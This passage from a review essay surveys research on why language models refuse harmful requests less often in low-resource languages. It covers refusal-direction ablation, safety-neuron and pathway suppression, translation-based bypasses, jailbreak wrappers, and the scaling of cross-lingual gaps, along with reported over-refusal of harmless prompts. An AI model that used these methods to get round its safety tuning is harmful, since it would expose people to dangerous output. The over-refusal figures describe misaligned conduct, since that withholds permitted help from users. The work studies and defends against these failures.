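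If the languages share a mechanism, it needs explaining why refusal still fails in some of them. Wang and colleagues think that outside English, the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts lie too close together for the mechanism to work reliably. Harmful prompts that got past refusal did lie between the two groups. To measure the separation, they used the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance to its own group (*a*) with its average distance to the other group (*b*):

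silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*

The average score is near 1 if the groups of harmful and harmless prompts are compact and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models, at 0.50 in Llama compared with 0.22 in German. But the score doesn't predict in which languages a model will fail to refuse. Llama separated the two groups better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to unusually compact groups.

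Compliance in this study also means only that the model didn't refuse. The same Llama model understood very few of the Yoruba prompts that Anyanwu and colleagues sent it, so confusion probably accounts for much of its 83% compliance rate.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba is clearly low-resource. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the study on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian (class 3 in Joshi and colleagues' classification), Bashkir and Tajik (both class 1). The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts in each language, depending on which language's refusal direction Ivanova suppressed.

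| Direction suppressed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The model already complied with most prompts in Bashkir and Tajik, which left little room for an increase. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the rise by the largest rise possible:

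effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (100% − compliance before)

For the English direction in Tajik, this gives 7.1 / 8.0, or 0.89. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no positive effect of any size in either language. Ivanova concludes that universality comes in degrees, and that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language.

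The table supports that conclusion better for Bashkir than for Tajik. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, an effect of 0.63. The corrected effects are also unstable where compliance has little room to increase. The model initially refused only about 45 prompts in Tajik, so a handful of changed responses would shift the result considerably.

Strengthening the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at the layer Ivanova used for these tests, but resembled it more at later layers. The model may therefore have a signal related to refusal in Bashkir, but at a different layer than in English.

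In this model, the silhouette scores roughly follow safety, at 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and between 0.05 and 0.09 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. Yet Yoruba scored 0.29 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, above Chinese, so the score varies considerably even within one model family. Ivanova tested only one model and used machine translations. She checked them through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than as a native speaker.

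### Harm that registers without a refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, June 2026) disputes the idea that harmful and harmless prompts are too hard to tell apart in low-resource languages. The study extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages and used the same three models. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

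Aziz and colleagues calculated one direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored the prompts in every language along it. They measured how often a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one, which would be half the time if the scores were unrelated to harmfulness. In most languages, the harmful prompt scored higher over 85% of the time, including in some where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts.

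The scores were lower in low-resource languages. Suppose that in English, harmful prompts score about 10, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If harmful prompts in Khmer score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, the scores still separate the two groups perfectly, but the model refuses none of the harmful prompts. Strengthening the direction restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although it had to be strengthened more than in high-resource ones.

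This suggested a simple repair. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the hidden states, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, and strengthened the direction only when the classifier flagged a prompt. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had flagged but the model still didn't refuse after the intervention. The clearest case was Amharic in Qwen, where the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts and the model refused fewer than half of those.

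The title's claim is stronger than the evidence. Aziz and colleagues call their direction a "harmfulness direction", but they calculate it in essentially the same way, and from the same kind of prompts, as the "refusal direction" of Wang and colleagues. The harmful prompts come from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a collection of general instructions, so the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. A direction could separate them because some prompts mention bombs or drugs, even if the model did not represent what the user wanted. In another test, on Indonesian and related languages, the classifiers did worst on privacy and misleading information, where the wording is less obviously dangerous than in a request for a weapon. A stricter test would use harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words, such as a question about how to hand in old ammunition.

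*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives better evidence that detection and refusal are separate steps. It examines a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. A classifier could identify a prompt's language 99.6% of the time at the first layer but only 40% of the time in the middle layers, so the middle layers seem to represent content in a form that the languages largely share. The model detects harm in these layers. The change that accompanies refusal comes mostly later, and its direction is almost unrelated to that of the harm signal. A model built this way could detect harm in Hindi and still fail to refuse. Detection also differed between languages, as the harm signal was about one and a half times as strong in English as in any of the Indian languages.

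*Minionese* found two kinds of failure. The model internally represented some harmful prompts as harmful but did not refuse them. In the lowest-resource languages, it did not represent a small number of harmful prompts as harmful at all. The internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts was also weaker in the lower resource tiers and did not recover in later layers.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

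Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Native speakers of four African languages corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then rewrote each one in more natural local terms. This gave a literal and a localised version of every prompt. The team calculated a direction for each language and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

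share retained = (English direction · other direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. The share is 100% for identical directions and zero for unrelated ones, and it is negative if they point partly in opposite ways. These are the results for the literal prompts:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
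|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than a tenth of the English direction. Native speakers who read the models' responses also judged Llama better at refusing in Swahili than in the other three languages.

Within each language, the directions for the literal and localised prompts were almost identical, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996 (1 means the same direction). Oppong and colleagues infer that the models encode the meaning of these prompts without this leading them to refuse. But the similarity is weak evidence of understanding, because both directions are measured from the same average of safe prompts. Any difference between the harmful prompts as a whole and the safe ones, such as being phrased as questions, makes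 the two directions more similar. If this common difference has a length of 10, and the literal and localised versions each add an unrelated difference of length 1, the similarity is 100 / 101, or 0.99, even if the model understood neither version.

A second problem is that the safe prompts came from different datasets in different languages. The Twi prompts came from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the English ones from a dataset of prompts for safety research. A low retained share could therefore partly reflect differences between the datasets. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts throughout, and their shared direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in Amharic and Swahili.

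The responses often suggest poor understanding. When asked in Twi for an offensive joke, Qwen replied in French and said the question seemed to be in Wolof. Mistral's replies to one Amharic prompt weren't real words. The paper's main example of understanding without refusal is a Swahili reply in which Mistral offers to find a buyer for stolen goods. The paper's text describes this reply as coherent, but the note accompanying the example describes only a limited understanding of the prompt. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that the way tokenizers split Amharic probably distorts the measurements before any safety mechanism acts.

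### Safety neurons and pathways

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied neurons, which they define as single rows or columns in some of the tables of numbers that make up a model. In each language, they picked out the neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. The shared safety neurons, those that English had in common with Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans or Nepali, made up less than 0.3% of the total.

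Switching off all of a language's safety neurons in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B raised the unsafe-response rate by 26 to 37 percentage points, averaged across languages. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by less than 3 points. Switching off only the shared neurons raised it by 6 to 12 points in the languages other than English, which is much less than the full set did, although the paper describes the two effects as comparable. Shared neurons therefore contribute to refusal in those languages, but probably don't account for most of it.

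Languages with more shared neurons also had lower unsafe-response rates. That fits the idea that these neurons help safety behavior transfer from English, but having more pretraining text might separately give a language both more shared neurons and better safety.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues updated only the English safety neurons, using safety examples in English and other languages. When they left Bengali out of the data, Llama's unsafe-response rate in Bengali still fell from roughly 70% to 14%. This suggests that a developer can extend refusal to a language without adding text or safety examples in that language, as do the results of Neuwinger and colleagues for languages without safety data. Li and colleagues found that the neurons involved in toxic text work across languages, which they give as the reason English-only tuning against toxicity carried over to other languages.

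*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu et al., 2026) extended the approach from single neurons to pathways, which are pairs of neurons in successive layers that act together on harmful prompts. Suppressing the pathways shared with English raised unsafe-response rates in other languages by 10 to 59 points, while suppressing random pathways made little difference. In Qwen3 8B, suppressing the shared pathways raised the rate more than suppressing all the safety pathways (59 points against 50 on one benchmark), which is puzzling because the full set includes the shared ones. The interventions may therefore disturb the model in ways that have little to do with safety.

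Miao and colleagues argue that poor understanding can't fully explain the failures, because a model can answer a general-knowledge question correctly and then comply with a harmful request in the same language. But recognising harm can take more than recalling a fact, as ChatGPT's trouble with "commonsense safety" outside English showed.

### From a measurement to a cause

Even if a model registers harm but doesn't refuse, missing safety tuning isn't necessarily the cause. Pretraining on little Khmer could leave the model with hidden states that register harm in Khmer only weakly. English safety tuning would then teach it to refuse at a level that Khmer prompts seldom reach. More Khmer text might raise the scores, and safety examples in Khmer might lower the level needed for a refusal. Either could close the gap, so we can't tell from the low scores which was missing. Aziz and colleagues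 repaired part of the gap with a small number of safety examples, but that could work even if the gap began with scarce Khmer text.

Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses the Cyrillic script. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 67% of harmful prompts in Persian, while Ivanova found that the larger Qwen2.5 14B refused only 8% in Tajik. The two studies used different judges and translation tools, but these are unlikely to account for such a large difference. If Alibaba did no more safety tuning in Persian than in Tajik, most of the difference probably comes from how well the models process each script, which depends on pretraining text and tokenization.

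Weak similarity to English isn't specific to safety either, since Uppadhyay and colleagues found that it is also associated with low scores on harmless tasks. A more informative approach would be to measure hidden states in versions of one model that differ only in their safety tuning, such as those Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on data in different languages. All versions would share the same pretraining text, so any change in the scores for harmful prompts would have to come from the tuning.

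Most of the models in these studies have 7 to 14 billion parameters and may not represent the much larger ones that most people use. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could identify the goal of a harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did so for 99% of the English requests, but for only 10% to 48% of those in four lower-resource languages. The study's other groups of models managed 60% to 95% in the same languages. When the small models identified the goal, requests led to harm about as often in those languages as in English (71% and 68%), while the remaining requests led to harm less often than in English. A model that understands most requests may fail for different reasons from one that understands few, so a broken link between detection and refusal in an 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence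 about why a much larger one fails.

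## Whether the gap shrinks as models grow

Most models researchers have retrained or examined internally are small, while the models people use keep getting larger. If growth alone closed safety gaps between languages, a developer could wait for the next model instead of paying for safety data in Swahili. Whether the gap shrinks depends partly on how it is measured, because different measures can show that it halved, stayed the same or widened between the same two models.

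### Scaling laws

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and researchers average this over a large sample of text. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 14% (e^−2), and a loss of 1 to 37%.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. The standard one, known as the Chinchilla law, dates from 2022:

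loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its training set are, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The other two terms are the reducible loss. The multipliers A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they fall as N and D grow.

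Suppose for now that text is plentiful, so that only the term with N matters. If English and another language have the same exponent and differ only in their multipliers, then

ratio of reducible losses = A_other / A_English

difference between them = (A_other − A_English) / N^α

The ratio of the reducible losses doesn't depend on model size N, so it stays the same as models grow, while the difference shrinks. If the reducible losses are 1 in English and 2 in the other language, a model large enough to halve the first also halves the second, giving 0.5 and 1. The gap falls from 1 to 0.5, but the other language still has twice the reducible loss of English. With an exponent of 0.4, each halving requires a model 5.7 times as large (2^(1/0.4)).

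If the exponents differ, the difference and the ratio between the two languages' reducible losses can move in opposite directions. For example, if the exponent is 0.4 in English and 0.2 in the other language, making the model ten times as large lowers the reducible loss from 1 to 0.40 in English and from 2 to 1.26 in the other language. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.86, but the ratio grows from 2 to 3.2.

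When text is scarce, the term with D matters too, and a larger model doesn't reduce it. If that term is 0.1 in English and 0.9 in the other language, the gap can't fall below 0.8 however large the model becomes. Only more text in that language, or help from text in other languages, can lower the gap further.

### How accuracy gaps can widen while loss gaps fall

Users care about right answers, and accuracy often follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while the loss is high, climbs quickly, and then levels off near 100%. As an example, take the logistic curve from item response theory:

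accuracy = logistic(4 × (1 − reducible loss))

Each model in the table is large enough to halve the previous model's reducible loss, and the other language always has twice the reducible loss of English.

| Model | Loss, English / other | Gap in loss | Accuracy, English / other | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 4 | 2 | 2% / 0% | 2 points |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 | 50% / 2% | 48 points |
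| 3 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 | 88% / 50% | 38 points |
| 4 | 0.25 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 95% / 88% | 7 points |
| 5 | 0.125 / 0.25 | 0.125 | 97% / 95% | 2 points |

The gap in loss halves at every step. The gap in accuracy jumps from 2 points to 48 and then falls back to 2, because English reaches the steep part of the curve one model earlier. Someone comparing only models 1 and 2 would conclude that growth widens the gap between languages, while someone comparing only models 3 and 4 would conclude that growth narrows it. Measured in log-odds, the accuracy gap is four times the loss gap, so it falls at every step. Safety gaps are also differences between rates, so they can widen and narrow in the same way without any change in the underlying trend.

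### The effect of a language's share of the text

An early attempt to bring languages into the formula came from He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*. They trained more than 100 models with between 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 23 languages, which they grouped into five families. Their formula adds the sampling share *p*, the fraction of the training tokens that comes from a family:

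loss = (E + A / N^α + B / D^β) × p^(−γ)

Each family has its own constants. The last factor is a penalty for sharing the training set with other families, and it equals 1 when the model trains on that family alone. Its exponent, γ, was lowest for the Germanic languages (0.068) and highest for the Indic group (0.131). If a developer samples text in proportion to how much there is, the Indic languages get 7.9% of the tokens. The formula then gives a penalty factor of 1.39, which means their loss is 39% higher than in a model trained only on Indic languages.

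He and colleagues found that γ stayed the same regardless of model or training set size. At a share of 7.9%, the Indic penalty was 1.407 in the smallest model and 1.405 in the largest, which was 14 times the size. Because the loss fell, the extra loss due to the small share also fell, from about 0.29 to 0.23. The penalty is the fixed ratio from the derivation, although here it applies to the whole loss and not just the reducible part.

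Changing the share had a much larger effect on the ratio. When He and colleagues raised the Indic share to 30%, the penalty dropped to about 1.21 in the small model and 1.22 in the large one. The Germanic languages lost more than half of their share, and their penalty rose from about 1.09 to between 1.14 and 1.16.

The formula's penalty for a small share also multiplies the irreducible loss, so even an unlimited supply of Hindi text would not make up for a small share. That can't be right for very large training sets, in which 8% is an enormous amount of text. The formula also assumes that a family's loss depends only on its own share. He and colleagues tested this by holding the Romance share fixed while they varied the mix of Germanic and Slavic text, and the Romance loss barely moved. But when they split the Indic languages into two groups, more text in one group helped the other. Working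 with whole families avoids that problem, but it averages Hindi with Nepali, so the formula can't show whether the gap between two related languages shrinks.

### ATLAS

A larger study dropped the assumption that families don't help each other. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their data covered more than 400 languages, and they measured the loss in 48. They kept the Chinchilla law but replaced D with an effective amount of text:

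effective text = text in the language + τ₁ × text in language 1 + τ₂ × text in language 2 + ... + τ_other × all remaining text

Each τ is a transfer weight. If the weight of English for Swahili were 0.01, 100 tokens of English would be worth one token of Swahili. The formula also discounts repeated text. If a language has U unique tokens, repetition can never make them worth more than U × (1 + 1/λ), where λ is a constant fitted to the data. This matters for Swahili, which has 770 million tokens in the dataset, compared with 2.8 trillion for English. In the Swahili and Hindi experiments, further training helped less as the models trained on the same text repeatedly.

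Longpre and colleagues compared their formula with that of He and colleagues on training runs left out of the fitting. For new mixtures of languages, their formula predicted 82% of the variation in loss and the older one 70%. For the largest models, theirs predicted 89%, while the older one did worse than guessing the average loss. This is a reason not to apply He and colleagues' fixed penalty to models far larger than the ones they trained.

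The derivation depends on whether languages share an exponent, and the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's phrase "nearly parallel" suggests. In models trained on a single language, the fitted exponents range from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French, with English at 0.41. In models trained on many languages, the exponents for the six languages reported are all between 0.16 and 0.21. If these estimates are right, the ratio between languages would stay roughly fixed as a multilingual model grows. But the estimates are unstable. Changing only the tokenizer's vocabulary changed the English exponent from 0.41 to 0.63, and the Swahili fit gives an irreducible loss of zero, which would mean that Swahili text is perfectly predictable.

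#### Which languages help each other

To measure transfer, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on pairs of languages in equal amounts. They counted how many tokens such a model needed to match the loss of a model that had read 42 billion tokens of the target language alone:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model / tokens for the monolingual model)

Only half of the bilingual model's training text is in the target language. If it needs 84 billion tokens in total, it has trained on the same 42 billion in the target language, so the score is zero, which means the second language neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means it helped. The published table covers 1,444 combinations of 38 languages, but the team measured only about 90 directly and estimated the rest from experiments that used less compute.

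English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table. Most pairs, though, interfered with each other. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. In larger models, helpful pairs helped slightly more and the interference shrank towards zero. This is the study's best evidence that gaps should narrow as models grow, especially for languages with a different script from English. But the evidence is about predicting text, and nobody has shown that refusals carry over more easily for the same reason.

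#### The cost of adding languages

Larger models often cover more languages too, which uses up some of the extra capacity. For a model trained on K languages in equal shares, Longpre and colleagues fitted

loss = E + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

where D is now the amount of text per language. The positive exponent means that more languages need a larger model. The negative one means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others help. To go from K languages to 4K without any loss of quality, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or about 3.8 times the computation. Each language then gets 32% less text than before. A developer who adds languages without enlarging the model makes the existing ones worse. The experiments stopped at 50 languages, and commercial training sets are far from equal shares.

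### Gaps on capability tests

Loss is a step removed from what a model can do, and test scores give a less tidy picture. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, tested models in 17 languages on ten tasks, including mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions. For most tasks, three native speakers corrected each translated question. The study defines a model's gap on a task as

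gap = average over the 16 other languages of max(English score − score in the language, 0)

Larger models scored higher on average in nearly every task. But in most families, the larger of two models had the smaller gap on only slightly more than half of the tasks. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the 9-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap than the 27-billion-parameter model on most tasks.

The S-shaped curve could explain some of this. Llama 3.1 8B answered an average of 24% of the science questions correctly across the languages. The questions offer four choices, so a model that guessed would score 25% in every language and have no gap. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 36%, which is far enough above chance for scores to differ between languages. DeepSeek-V3, a still larger model, scored over 50% in English and French and under 40% in Telugu.

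The definition itself adds some noise because it ignores languages in which a model does better than in English. If half of the languages scored 5 points above English and half scored 5 points below, the average difference would be zero but the gap would be 2.5. Qwen2.5 did in fact do better on the science questions in Korean than in English. Counting the tasks on which a gap shrank also doesn't measure how much it shrank.

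Languages that were missing from pretraining benefit least from growth. *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) tested three families of models in 204 languages, of which each family had seen between 30 and 46 during pretraining. The models sorted sentences by topic and translated into English, both with and without two worked examples. For each combination, the team fitted straight lines to the scores for seen and unseen languages as model size increased. The line was steeper for the seen languages in all ten comparisons, so the gap widened. In two of them, the scores for unseen languages fell slightly as the models grew.

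Many of the slopes were close to zero, and the models (XGLM, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) were older ones with at most 7.5 billion parameters. Weak models are on the lower part of the S-shaped curve, where we would expect gaps to widen. Scores for an unseen language were also much higher when the training data included a close relative. Asturian, which has little text, scored 0.52 on the topic task, close to Spanish at 0.56. Croatian, which has far more text but no close relative among the seen languages, scored 0.32.

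### Why unsafe answers might rise before they fall

Safety could follow a different path from capability. A model that can't read a language gives few harmful answers in it. As the model learns the language, it first becomes able to help with harmful requests, and only later do its refusals carry over from English. On this hypothesis, the unsafe-response rate rises with capability and then falls. A simple version is

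unsafe-response rate = share of prompts the model could answer usefully × (1 − share of those it refuses)

The numbers in the table are invented to show the pattern.

| Stage | Could answer | Refuses, of those | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| 4 | 95% | 80% | 19% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 2% |

If the rate in English is 2% throughout, the safety gap grows from 3 points to 46 and then disappears. The size of the peak depends on how far refusal lags behind capability. If the two shares rose together, the rate would peak at 25%. If the model refused 98% of what it could answer from the start, there would be no peak.

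The rise is easier to justify than the fall. Greater capability lets a model write better answers almost by definition, but it guarantees refusal only if the safety tuning covers the language, directly or by transfer. Otherwise, the rate could level off at stage 3. For a model that rarely refuses in any language, the rate might keep rising with capability, which would fit the finding that Grok is least safe in English.

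*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) describes African languages as in the middle of this process, with capability growing and safety tuning lagging. It bases this on earlier work, including a finding that models can sometimes recognise harmful content in these languages but don't reliably refuse to produce it. It does not test whether the rate later falls.

Harmful answers also rise and then fall with ability across languages within a single model. When Yong, Menghini and Bach tested GPT-4 in 2023, it gave harmful answers far more often in Zulu than in Guarani, where most of its replies were unusable. It almost never gave them in English. Guarani would be near the start of the curve, Zulu near the top and English at the end. But the three languages differ in much besides GPT-4's ability in them, so a better test would follow one language as a model grows.

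### Two sizes of the same model

One test is to compare two models from the same family that differ only in size. Anyanwu and colleagues tested Llama 8B and Llama 70B in Yoruba. The unsafe-response rate rose from 0.11 in the smaller model to 0.31 in the larger one, while comprehension rose from 0.08 to 0.31, as the first half of the hypothesis predicts. However, the smaller model was Llama 3.1 and the larger one Llama 3.3, so they also differed in their tuning.

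The Swiss Apertus models allow a cleaner comparison between sizes because the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions belong to the same release. Neuwinger and colleagues tested both on direct requests from HarmBench and on prompts from WildGuardMix, many of which hide the request in a misleading story. They also measured how often each model refused harmless counterparts of the harmful prompts. The table includes the newer Apertus v1.5, which exists in the 8-billion size.

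| Model and prompts | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, translated | Gap (points) | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HarmBench | 8.5% | 10.1% | 1.6 | 10.2% |
| 70B, HarmBench | 8.5% | 13.0% | 4.5 | 5.3% |
| v1.5 8B, HarmBench | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.9 | 25.1% |
| 8B, WildGuardMix | 4.3% | 10.5% | 6.2 | 12.2% |
| 70B, WildGuardMix | 3.2% | 14.2% | 11.0 | 7.5% |
| v1.5 8B, WildGuardMix | 0.7% | 2.8% | 2.1 | 29.6% |

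The gap was wider in the larger model on both sets. The HarmBench result is less certain, because the English rate comes from 200 prompts, so 8.5% is only 17 answers. The team also rewrote some prompts to mention local groups and institutions. On the rewritten prompts, the larger model gave harmful answers less often than the smaller one for HarmBench (6.0% against 12.2%) and slightly more often for WildGuardMix (9.3% against 8.7%).

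The gap on translated prompts could be wider for the larger model because it is more able to help, or because it is less inclined to refuse in general. The 70B model refused only about half as many harmless prompts as the 8B one. In two other families, the larger model was also a later release. From Olmo 3 7B to Olmo 3.1 32B, harmful answers on the multilingual HarmBench prompts fell from 21.5% to 13.7%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 4.6%. From Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B, harmful answers fell from 15.9% to 5.3%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 7.7%. In all three families, the model that gave fewer harmful answers also refused more harmless prompts. Some of what looks like an effect of size may therefore be a difference in how strict the developer made each model.

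Llama 3.1, a second pair of models from one release, shows the opposite pattern. In the European languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, the gap between lower-resource and high-resource languages was 16.5 points in Meta's official 8B model and 2.8 points in the 70B model. In their retrained versions, the effect of size depended on the safety data. The larger model had the wider gap after tuning on English examples alone and the narrower gap after tuning on all 12 languages, although the pretraining text was the same. The small model's tendency to reply in English may exaggerate the first of these differences.

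Models of similar size can also have very different gaps. Neuwinger and colleagues tested three recent open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on HarmBench:

| Model | English | Translated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | +13.7 |

Olmo had the best English result of the three and by far the worst result in translation. The 16-point spread among these models, which are nearly the same size, is larger than the difference between the two Apertus models, even though one Apertus model has almost nine times as many parameters as the other. The developer's choice of training text and tuning seems to matter more than size.

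None of these comparisons can confirm the whole hypothesis, because two sizes can show a rise or a fall but not a peak. It is also easy to explain either result afterwards by assigning a rise to the early stages and a fall to the later ones. A proper test would measure comprehension, refusals and harmful answers in one language across four or five sizes of one model, all trained with the same recipe. The hypothesis would fail if harmful answers kept rising after comprehension was nearly complete, or if they fell while comprehension was still poor and the model seldom refused.

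### Changes between generations

Claims that newer models are safer in more languages usually refer to later generations, not just larger models. A new generation can bring a different mix of languages, better filtering, a new tokenizer and new safety tuning all at once. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus v1.5 gave harmful answers to 2.8% of the translated WildGuardMix prompts, down from 10.5% for the earlier version of the same size, and the gap to English shrank from 6.2 percentage points to 2.1. Its score in school mathematics rose from 63% to 80%, so weaker capability doesn't explain the improvement in safety.

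Excessive refusal explains some of it. The new version, v1.5, refused 29.6% of the harmless twins, compared with 12.2% for the old one. It also remained easy to manipulate. When Neuwinger and colleagues wrapped requests in ready-made jailbreak text, v1.5 gave harmful answers to 24.6% of them, compared with 31.8% for the old version.

For commercial models, the best comparison over time reuses the 315 prompts from the 2023 study in which Deng and colleagues found a gap. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran these prompts on 13 newer models in the same nine languages and English. The table gives the unsafe-response rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese minus the rate in four high-resource languages, including English.

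| Model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

In 2023, the corresponding gap for GPT-4 was 6.6 points. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models have essentially no gap on these prompts. According to the paper's text, every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is within a point of zero, but Gemini 3 Pro's gap is 2.8 points. Three models account for nearly all of the average gap, and the other ten average about −0.2 points. Two of the three are small, but the third is Mistral's flagship, and the small Gemma 2 has hardly any gap. So size alone doesn't predict which models have a large gap here either.

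Lee and colleagues describe the gap as largely closed for frontier models, and report that the average difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24). With 81,900 responses, a difference of that size would be about six standard errors if the responses were independent, so the test must have used a unit other than the individual response. The significance markers for single models are also unclear, since the −1.5 for Qwen 3 is marked significant and the +17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B is not. The results for individual OpenAI and Anthropic models are better evidence than the average that the gap has largely closed for frontier models.

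These results have other limits. The prompts have been public since 2023, and developers may have trained on them or similar ones, so the gap could be larger on new prompts. Swahili is the only African language in the set, so the results are weak evidence about Yoruba or Hausa. The rates don't show how much of the improvement came from larger models and how much from broader safety tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

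The main experiment in the same paper shows that a gap can change direction with the style of the prompt. Lee and colleagues assembled 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information, writing 496 themselves and taking 739 from FORTRESS, an existing benchmark. Native speakers translated the tasks into Korean, including the role play and similar tricks that disguise most of the requests. The team scored each response from 0 to 100 by how much dangerous detail it contained, with refusals counting as zero. Across 14 models, the average score was 10.2 points lower in Korean than in English. Korean responses were also half as long, which leaves less room for detail, but the difference remained when the team simply classified responses as harmful or not.

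When Lee and colleagues removed the disguises and asked for the same things directly, much of Korean's safety advantage over English disappeared. The closed models remained slightly safer in Korean, but the open ones became less safe in Korean than in English. Lee and colleagues suggest that the disguises had been tailored to English and became less effective when translated. A developer who tested an open model only on the disguised prompts would have concluded that Korean needed no further safety tuning.
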